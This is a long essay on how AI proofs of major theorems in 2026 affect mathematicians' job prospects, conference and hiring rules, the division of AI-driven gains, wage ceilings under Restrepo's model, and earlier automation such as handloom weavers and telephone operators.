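As late as February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow quoted him in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), compared AI to an early-stage graduate student, and warned that this could change quickly.

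On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies it, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together in about 2050. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. It passed Lean's check before anyone understood how it worked.

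### Papers as evidence of ability

Hiring committees can't observe mathematical talent directly, so they have relied on papers. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, uses Tao's term "proof scarcity" for the long period when correct proofs of hard results were rare, and journals, careers and prizes rewarded the people who found them. Tao calls the new situation "proof abundance".

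An invented example shows how much less a paper can reveal when proofs are abundant. Half of the applicants for a job are strong. Before AI, 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 10 per cent of the others had an impressive paper, so the chance that an applicant with such a paper was strong was

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 per cent

With AI, the shares rise to 90 and 70 per cent, and the chance falls to

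0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 per cent

This is barely better than picking an applicant at random, although the papers themselves may be as good as ever.

The other evidence has problems too. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that theorists list authors alphabetically, so committees already struggled to tell who had done what. Authors now often disclose how they used AI, but they will word these statements carefully once their jobs depend on them. Recommendation letters could fill the gap, but AI seems to be writing many of those too. Committees may trust people who made their name before 2026, which would put new PhDs at a disadvantage.

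Access to good models also matters. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed other young mathematicians for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 per cent used at least some of their own money, and only 23 per cent had one through their department or university. DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of all respondents paid $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between people who can afford the strongest models and those who can't. Even $200 a month didn't buy access to the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts, which the company had not released.

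AI can also take away the results that beginners used to publish. Several respondents had become reluctant to talk about unfinished work. In one case, a visiting student heard a laboratory present a problem, solved it with AI and sent the proof to the laboratory's head. Another respondent thought it was no longer possible to publish partial results, because someone might quickly use AI to solve the whole problem. A doctoral student who needs two years to get a first result is more vulnerable to this than a professor with 50 papers.

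A doctorate certifies an original contribution, and a student may now find it much harder to choose a question that will still be open three years later. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, relays the argument that universities can no longer promise a first-year student the chance to make such a contribution. That goes too far, since mathematicians can always ask new questions.

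### A postdoc or computing time

One respondent to the MIT survey imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI use for a professor and hiring a postdoc at $40,000 a year. For a funder that wants only theorems, the postdoc would have to produce 20 times as many as the AI to be worth the money.

Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, follows this reasoning to the conclusion that society should divide its mathematics budget between people and machines according to how much mathematical truth each can produce. He rejects that conclusion because he regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. An administrator may not accept that definition, but there are more practical objections. Postdocs help students and often teach, and some later become professors. Somebody also has to choose the problems and judge whether the answers matter.

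The postdoc therefore only has to be worth $40,000 for everything that AI doesn't do. This is a much easier test than matching AI's output of theorems, but it becomes harder to pass as AI improves. The comparison also describes a respondent's fear, not a decision a university has made.

### The MIT survey

Brandenberger and colleagues kept their questionnaire open from 17 September to 8 October 2026. They asked friends and colleagues at other universities to send it round their departments, and it spread by word of mouth and through group chats. They received replies from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent were graduate students and 15 per cent postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics.

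The table shows how they saw their prospects. The 69.9 per cent figure comes from Brandenberger and colleagues, the tenure-track answers come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), and the other figures come from Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). A tenure-track job can lead to a permanent professorship.

| | Worse | Better | Other answers |
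|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% | 9% | 21% |
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Effect of AI on motivation for research | 77% | 10% | 13% |

Radar Digital also reports that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI and that 8 per cent had already decided to do so.

A random sample of 266 people would give the 69.9 per cent figure a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But these people chose to respond, and those who were worried about AI probably had more reason to. If mathematicians whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be about 54 per cent. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44 per cent. The survey is therefore good evidence that pessimism is common among young mathematicians, but not that 70 per cent of them are pessimistic.

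It is much weaker evidence about how many will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 per cent counts the same as someone who has given up. The question about staying didn't mention AI, so people worried about research funding could have given the same answer, although a questionnaire on AI would have made them think about AI. The answers about tenure-track jobs are predictions, mostly by people who have not yet applied for one.

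Almost all of the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so respondents may have become more pessimistic since. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at Bristol who posted his own *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), understands that others are planning a proper survey with social scientists, which may provide better data.

Opinions in the free-text answers varied widely. One respondent found it equally plausible that AI would raise or lower demand for mathematicians. Another worried less about getting a tenure-track job than about what use a mathematician would be five or ten years into it. If many of the pessimists leave, those who stay will face less competition, because the number of posts doesn't depend on how many people want them.

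### New rules for publishing and hiring

Theoretical computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, and STOC is one of the most prestigious. It received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions had already risen by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, both theory conferences. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, they had tripled to 60,000.

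The committee was worried about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the solution. It introduced several rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes and explain the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

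Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

STOC's public list now has 1,665 papers, more than the committee expected even with the limit. The limit affects authors who would have submitted six or more papers, but not the many people who used to submit nothing and might now submit one. If STOC accepts as many papers as before, an author's chance of acceptance will fall by about half. Young researchers who need a STOC paper to get a job will be hurt most.

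In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries that the limit may hurt students whose adviser is an author of many papers, since the adviser may have to choose which ones to submit. He also worries that the videos may hurt people who aren't native English speakers.

A group of theory faculty has proposed similar changes to hiring. In a statement that Fortnow recommends, they ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. They also ask committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

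A limit of three works removes the reward for producing dozens of papers with AI, but candidates with a better model still have an advantage, since it may well produce their three best results. The exemption for earlier work also favours people who started sooner. A candidate who finished a doctorate in 2025 can submit every paper from it, while a student who began that year may have only three works to show by 2030.

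Some European institutions have used such limits for years. Huiberts explains in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that British research assessments and the German and Dutch funding agencies judge people on a few selected publications. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Applicants who don't know whether a committee will limit the number of papers still have a reason to write many.

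In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, propose that committees stop basing decisions on papers alone and give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. They want the profession to value deep understanding and judgement over being first to prove something.

This would restore some of the information that papers have lost, because a candidate can't easily fake understanding during an hour of questions. But a committee with 300 applicants would need 600 hours to examine each of them for two hours, so it will probably examine only ten, and it would still have to choose them using the weakened evidence of papers, letters and universities. Oral examinations also favour confident speakers, much as the STOC videos may.

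Young researchers need to know the new hiring criteria before they spend years on work that committees will no longer value. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then to reward them.

### Will society pay for more mathematicians?

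The new proofs have created work for people. The Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that only about 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer can check. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that even a checked proof can mislead if somebody has translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly. He found that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and he expects people to correct and rewrite them over time.

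Mathematicians call this work "digestion", though some dislike the word. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, studied the proof with several other leading experts and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a month after the proof's release, she was giving two-hour lectures on it.

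Etingof and Gerovitch think society will still need mathematicians for such work, as well as to teach, choose questions and apply mathematics in areas such as AI safety. They add that donors gave some endowments specifically for academic mathematics, so universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) argues that if people want human experts to train them, universities will have to hire such experts.

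These are better reasons to expect that the profession will survive than that it will grow. Moshkovitz and the other experts already had jobs. If each of the 722 manuscripts took one person a month to digest, digesting them all would take about 60 person-years, or 0.2 per cent of a year's work by the 28,000 people with mathematics doctorates in American universities. They could do it in time they now spend proving their own theorems, so no new posts would be needed.

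Much larger releases could change this calculation, but AI can also help explain proofs. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable account of the Unique Games proof and got one. If explaining proofs also becomes easy, universities will have even less reason to expand.

WashU's *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* notes that AI could reduce the number of posts for mathematicians while making their function more important. Funders don't automatically pay for something because it is needed. One respondent to the MIT survey found it hard to imagine anyone funding digestion on a large scale, and suspected that tenured professors were deluding themselves. Research posts therefore seem more likely to decrease than increase, though the demand for teaching should prevent a collapse.

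### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

The closest precedent for a sudden rise in the supply of theorems is the emigration of Soviet mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. More than 1,000 left, and about a third settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

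Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War and specialised in different subjects. Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the subjects in which the Soviets were strong. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans with a lot of overlap and those with little. A bad year for university budgets would hurt both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the Soviet arrivals.

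The Americans whose research overlapped most with the newcomers' published far less than expected from their age and earlier output, even though they could have gained the most from the new ideas. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing early, and less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for this shortfall, so the country's mathematical output grew much less than the number of arrivals would suggest.

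Competition for a limited number of posts is a likely reason. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) describes how leading universities gave senior chairs to recent Soviet émigrés. Grigory Margulis joined Yale in 1991, and his former adviser Yakov Sinai became a professor at Princeton in 1993. Each took a post that another mathematician might have had.

AI doesn't fill paid academic posts, so it can't displace mathematicians in quite this way. Its proofs compete with theirs for journal space and recognition, and leave them fewer open problems to work on. But AI will reduce the number of posts only if universities or funders move money away from those posts. Mathematicians today can also use AI in their own research for $200 a month, whereas Americans in the 1990s couldn't hire a Soviet mathematician at that price.

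In other respects the present case looks worse. An American mathematician whose subject was full of Soviet experts could move to one where they were weak, but AI proves theorems in many fields at once. The emigration also ended, while AI continues to improve. Borjas and Doran's study is good evidence that a flood of new results can harm established researchers and need not create more jobs, but it can't show how large the harm from AI will be.

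### AI and university budgets

Academic hiring was already weak when AI began to prove important theorems. Harvard announced a hiring freeze in March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's October release. Fortnow's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists several other pressures on American universities, including visa policy, less research money from the National Science Foundation and a coming decline in the number of young people. Many universities have cut back or stopped hiring.

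Linguistics is a useful comparison because AI proofs can't have hurt its job market. In *Job market update, fall 2026*, Deal (2026) counted the advertisements for professors on the field's main job list between 1 July and 15 November. The total was the third lowest on record for that period, after 2020 and 2025, and totals had been falling for ten years. Language models may have hurt linguistics in other ways, but the decline began around 2016, so it must have had other causes.

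In a survey by the American Statistical Association (ASA, 2026), 28 per cent of members in academia were concerned that federal budget cuts would lead to their dismissal or unpaid leave. The share of academics who were highly satisfied with their job security fell from 63 per cent in 2020 to 56 per cent in this survey, a smaller drop than among statisticians in companies. Even so, 85 per cent of all members would encourage a young person to enter the profession.

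AI is also creating some jobs. Despite the continuing freeze, Harvard's science departments opened at least five searches for professors who will use AI in their work, including two in statistics. The dean told departments that this was probably their only chance to add staff in the next year (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*). Fortnow has seen quite a few computer science departments advertise several jobs at once, perhaps because they need teachers for new AI degrees. He expects the strongest theorists to find good jobs and the next tier to struggle, since the universities still hiring are mostly rich private universities and leading state universities.

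Roughly half of people with mathematics doctorates work outside universities. Etingof and Gerovitch note that mathematicians who leave academia have historically found good jobs because of their analytical skills. Those jobs are often in software, finance or data analysis, where employers have cut back on beginners. Raymond and Dillon's findings on experienced engineers suggest that a doctorate may help.

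Research grant budgets would be a better guide than advertisements for professors to how much of the academic decline comes from AI, because a university that has lost both students and grants would cut the same posts even without AI. If grants stay the same size but pay for fewer postdocs and more computing, funders and professors are replacing people with AI. If spending on both postdocs and computing falls, the cause is probably a lack of money.

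## Who receives the gains

A university that spends grant money on AI instead of a postdoc moves income from a young mathematician to an AI company and the owners of its computers. A software company similarly moves income away from programmers when it gives their work to a coding agent. Who gains from any money saved depends largely on how much competition each business involved faces.

### How competition divides a saving

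Suppose a contractor sells a booking system for $120,000 and pays its programmers $100,000 of that. AI halves the labour cost to $50,000 but uses $2,000 worth of chips and electricity, which leaves a gain of $48,000. The table shows who gets this gain in five situations.

| Situation | Buyer | Contractor | AI supplier | Owners of chips and data centres | Remaining programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
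| Strong competition at every stage | $48,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The contractor has no serious rival | 0 | $48,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One AI supplier is far ahead and charges $40,000 | $10,000 | 0 | $38,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing is scarce and costs $30,000 to rent | $20,000 | 0 | 0 | $28,000 | 0 |
| Few people can check the AI's work, so their pay rises by $15,000 | $33,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $15,000 |

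The price of the system falls to $72,000 if competition is strong. An AI supplier without close rivals could charge the contractor almost $50,000, because the AI would still cost less than the programmers it replaces. Real markets combine these situations. A hospital that employs its own programmers is both buyer and employer, so it keeps both shares of the gain.

The table leaves out the programmers who lost half of the work and $50,000 in pay. If they find other work worth as much, the country is $48,000 better off. If they spend all of that time unemployed, their loss is slightly larger than everyone else's gain.

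A supplier may also charge less than its computing costs. If it charges $1,000 in the first situation, the buyer gains $49,000 and the supplier's investors lose $1,000. When suppliers make large losses this way, investors are funding part of the buyers' gain, and prices may rise once investors want a return.

### What an AI supplier earns and spends

Anthropic's accounts show only a small loss of this kind, if any. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Customers paid about 97 cents for every dollar the company spent. But the expenses included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue.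 Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge that did not benefit customers.

Competition seems to be passing some of the gain to buyers. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, roughly 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned.

A larger share goes to the owners of computers. Anthropic spent $5 billion, or 29 per cent of its revenue, on short-term computing in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That figure excludes its long-term contracts. The company told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under those contracts, as one would expect when computing is scarce. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

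Amazon and Google can gain both from renting out computing and from their shares in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) expected them to be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's share offering. Foreign manufacturers gain too. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

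Anthropic's staff receive a much smaller share of its revenue than programmers at an ordinary software company. Kabir found a quarterly employee bill of $1.7 billion in the prospectus, which is a tenth of third-quarter revenue. In the first section's example of a software company, programmers received two-thirds. When a customer moves $1 million from programmers' salaries to Claude, about $100,000 goes to Anthropic's staff. Chip makers and data centres also employ people, so workers' total share is higher than a tenth, but it is probably well below what the programmers received.

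### Small firms and people without technical training

People who know nothing about programming can gain too, such as a dentist who pays less for a booking system or an accountant who builds her own invoicing tool. A small firm can buy the same AI subscription as a large one, and can afford it more easily than young mathematicians who pay for their own.

The size of these gains is much less clear. Demirer and colleagues found a recent rise in new apps, but it did not increase the total use of new apps, so most of the extra apps have probably helped few people besides their makers. Non-programmers may gain most from tools they build only for themselves, which app stores don't record.

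Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that large firms usually capture the gains from a new technology first. Smaller firms meanwhile face high costs and interest rates. Daco based his judgement on earlier technologies, not on measurements of what AI has done for small firms. A better test would compare profits, prices and working hours at small firms that adopted AI at different times.

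### Pay and shares at the frontier labs

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, Fore (2026) values employees' holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. If that total includes the seven founders, who own about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million.

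The typical employee had less than the average because a few early employees owned so much. Fore reports that at least 400 early employees had holdings worth $100 million or more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites outside estimates that nearly all staff became millionaires and that up to 2,800, about half of the staff, had more than $10 million. The median employee therefore had roughly $10 million.

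Much of this wealth comes from stock options, which give staff the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 at the offer price. Staff other than the founders could sell only up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. They also owe tax, and the share price may fall before they can sell.

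These fortunes depended on joining early. Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The share price rose less, because the company issued new shares, so an employee who received $400,000 of shares in March 2025 would have had less than $10 million at the offer price. A graduate who joins now receives shares at today's price, and another 24-fold rise would make Anthropic worth more than the American economy produces in a year.

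Current pay is a better guide to what a new recruit might earn. Kabir's figures imply an average of almost $1.3 million a year per employee, more than nine times the median of $135,980 for American software developers. That comparison exaggerates how much more the labs pay for the same skills, because very high earners raise an average more than a median and the labs hire unusually experienced people. Engineers with the same training elsewhere probably earn well above the median, though few are likely to earn $1.3 million.

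Very few people receive this pay. If all 5,300 Anthropic employees counted as developers earning $1.3 million, and the rest of the country's 1.7 million developers earned the median, Anthropic's employees would raise the occupation's average pay by less than 3 per cent and barely change the median. If they divided their $232 billion among the four million employed graduates with computing or mathematics degrees, each graduate would receive a one-time payment of $58,000.

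### Why a few researchers earn so much

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in pay. For this to happen, customers must prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and one person must be able to serve a huge market at little extra cost. A singer can sell a recording to ten million people almost as easily as to ten thousand, so listeners everywhere can choose the best singer, and the second best sells far fewer recordings.

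AI research meets both conditions. A researcher who finds a better training method can have it applied to all of a lab's computers, and ten worse methods may not add up to a better one. If the method cuts the computing a lab needs by a share q, and the lab's computing budget is B, it saves

q × B

Anthropic's short-term computing alone costs about $20 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A researcher who cuts that cost by 1 per cent saves $20 million a year more than one who cuts it by 0.9 per cent, so Anthropic could pay the better researcher up to $20 million a year more. At a company that spends $1 million a year on computing, the same difference is worth only $1,000 a year.

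The researcher gets that $20 million only if another lab offers something close to it. Rival labs make such offers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a competitor's claim about offers to a few people, so it is a poor guide to normal pay.

Rosen's model helps explain those offers, but it doesn't explain the wealth of early recruiters and lawyers at Anthropic, who became rich because they owned shares in a company whose value rose. The model also gives little reason to expect higher pay for graduates elsewhere. Labs that recruit a few thousand people may force other employers to pay more for close substitutes, but most programmers and mathematicians are not close substitutes for a leading AI researcher.

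### Workers' share of national income

The labour share has fallen in the United States as a whole. Workers received 52.8 per cent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*. The share fell in the next quarter at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent, or about 0.4 percentage points in three months, according to the bureau's figures on FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) database page.

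By the US Commerce Department's separate measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of the whole economy's income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

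Most of the fall in US workers' share of national income came before generative AI. Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

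Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7 per cent and hours worked by only 0.3 per cent, while pay after inflation was flat or slightly lower. If workers still received 57 per cent of output, average pay would be about 8 per cent higher.

AI suppliers' sales are also too small to explain much of the fall in the labour share. Anthropic's $17 billion in sales is about 0.2 per cent of what the American economy produces in a quarter, and some of its customers are abroad. AI's total effect could be larger, because employers may save more by using AI than they pay for it. But the national figures don't show how much of the fall comes from those savings and how much from older causes. Daco doesn't think the labour share will necessarily stop falling at 50 per cent.

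### The wage ceiling

If AI can do a task as well as a person, the cost of the AI limits what an employer will pay the person. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a set of tests and an AI agent can write them for $20 of computing. An employer that can buy as much computing as it needs has no reason to pay the programmer more than $20 for the task, or $5 an hour.

The need to check an AI agent's work raises the ceiling on what a programmer can charge. If a senior engineer paid $100 an hour has to spend 30 minutes checking the agent's tests but not the programmer's, checking adds $50 to the agent's cost. That brings the total to $70, and the programmer can charge up to $17.50 an hour. When AI needs less checking, the ceiling falls even if computing costs stay the same.

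The ceiling applies to each task separately. A programmer who no longer writes tests can still earn $70 an hour for deciding what a customer needs, if AI can't do that. Pay for the whole job is at risk when AI can do every task in it more cheaply, or when so many people move to the remaining tasks that competition lowers the pay for them.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed*, by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), works out what happens if the ceiling applies to all work. Its two main assumptions are that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. It also assumes that markets are competitive, so people and computers earn what they add to output. Restrepo discloses that he has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

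For each kind of work, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human work, Q is the computing used and α (alpha) is the computing needed to replace one hour of human work. If α is 4, then 100 hours of human work and 40 units of computing produce as much as 110 hours.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it or an ever higher price for it. Energy production is a likely example. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is "supplementary". As computing power grows, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may still do some supplementary work without AI.

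The gains from specialising, which make trade worthwhile even when one country is better at everything, would not reserve any essential job for people. If people alone did an essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, so shifting some computing to it would add more to output than leaving that computing elsewhere.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

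Y = A(Q + H)

Q is now the economy's total computing, H is all human work measured by the computing needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Total wages are A × H, so the labour share is H/(Q + H). The next table uses invented numbers, with A = 1 and H = 100.

| Computing (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
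| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stop growing, but they stay above zero because a worker still saves computing that has other valuable uses. Owners of computing receive nearly all of the extra income. Pay for supplementary work is limited too, since a high enough wage would make that work worth automating.

In principle, total wages don't fall below their level before AI, because any group of workers could still produce as they did then, and an efficient market can't value their work at less than they would make that way. This argument can fail if the workers also need land or energy that AI companies will pay more for. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models people and machines as perfect substitutes that both need other capital, and in that model wages decline as machines accumulate.

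Programmers' pay may fall even if total wages rise. A programmer may earn most of a $70 hourly wage from a scarce skill that AI can't yet replace. Once AI can do every task that needs the skill, pay drops to the cost of the computing that does the same work. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects a gradual transition that gives people time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and automation depends only on better algorithms, pay can drop suddenly. The arrival of AI proofs in 2026 looks more like a sudden change.

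Wages do better in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes both people and computers more productive. If computing grows by 20 per cent a year and the parameter that measures how quickly ideas become harder to find is 2, technology and wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. The labour share still approaches zero, but workers become much richer. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) also find that automated research can make wages recover after automation has pushed them down, though they think scarce resources will probably limit the growth.

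### Scarce computing, human work and slow adoption

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) stress in *Discussion* that Restrepo's predictions concern a world with abundant computing, which is still far off. On the estimates Restrepo cites, the world's computers have about the raw power of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. This doesn't show how many programmers AI could replace, because capacity has grown since the 2023 estimate behind that figure and AI may need far less power than a brain to write a program. But scarce computing raises the wage ceiling. If customers bid up the $20 of computing in the earlier example to $200, the programmer can earn up to $50 an hour.

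Some work may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing "human touch", and asks whether parents would refuse much better medical care for their sick child because a machine provided it. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for concerts or schools. If people always spent a tenth of their income on work reserved for humans, the labour share could not fall below about 10 per cent. A preference for human work would help mathematics teachers more than programmers, since few customers care who wrote their software.

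*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers essential physical work that machines can't do. If such work always receives a fixed share of income, such as 30 per cent, workers would keep that share no matter how much computing expands the economy. But the wages would go to people who do the physical work, so a programmer might have to become an electrician to earn them.

Restrepo's model also assumes that employers automate work as soon as it is profitable, but reorganising takes time. If it takes ten years, existing staff may earn more than the model's wage ceiling for a quarter of a 40-year career. The delay helps new graduates less, because employers can stop hiring before they automate the work.

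## What earlier automation did to skilled workers

Restrepo's model describes an economy with far more computing power than exists today. Evidence about real workers comes from earlier automation, which people cite both to reassure computing students and to alarm them. Five well-known cases are British handloom weavers, American telephone operators, the people who did calculations before electronic computers, the first programmers, and bank tellers. The outcomes differed because the machines took over different amounts of the work, customers did not always want more of the product, and some workers had much better alternatives than others.

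### Handloom weavers

In the 1780s, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful in Britain, but people still had to weave it into cloth by hand. Demand for weavers rose, and they earned so much in the 1790s that historians call the decade their golden age. Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings helped end that golden age. The more a weaver cost, the more a mill could save with a machine, so even an inefficient power loom was worth developing, and the power loom then devalued the weavers' skills.

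Something similar could happen in software. If code becomes cheap, the people who review it could become scarce and valuable, as weavers did when yarn became cheap. Their high pay would give AI companies a stronger reason to automate reviewing.

Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833, according to Edward Baines's 1835 history of the cotton industry. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed well before most of their jobs disappeared. In the Lancashire town of Bolton, their average weekly pay fell from 33 shillings in 1795 to 14 in 1815 and 5.5 by about 1830, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm. Prices also fell after 1815, so the loss in purchasing power was smaller. George Henry Wood later estimated that the number of handloom cotton weavers stayed at about 240,000 throughout the 1820s and then dropped to about 43,000 by 1850.

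Power looms can't explain the first part of the fall in weavers' pay, because there were few of them in 1813. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and the golden age had attracted many new weavers. The number of computing degrees also rose sharply before the job market weakened.

The next generation went to work in the mills, where the number of jobs grew quickly. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers increased. With a fiftieth of the labour per yard, mills had to sell 50 times as much cloth to employ as many weavers. Cloth became so much cheaper that customers bought far more of it.

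This is a success story only for factory weavers, whose numbers started from almost nothing, and it leaves out the people who wove by hand. Bessen also notes that factory wages stagnated for decades before they rose sharply, because technical skills and training took that long to become standardised. An American weaver in 1902 ran seven or eight power looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver a century earlier. Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour to what weavers had learned rather than to new inventions. Mill owners and cloth buyers gained long before the weavers did, and a Bolton weaver who was 30 in 1815 would probably not have lived to see the good wages.

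### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, an operator had to connect each American telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Most operators were young women. In 1920, about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T, which dominated the industry, then began to install dial telephones and mechanical switches so that callers could connect local calls themselves. By 1940, 60 per cent of the telephones in its network had dials.

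*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial service by 1940. The cities switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. This allowed the economists to compare how young women's employment changed in a city after its switch with how it changed over the same years in cities that had not switched. They also adjusted for city size, because AT&T tended to convert larger cities first.

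The comparison works well because a small city usually switched all at once, in a few minutes. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 then fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

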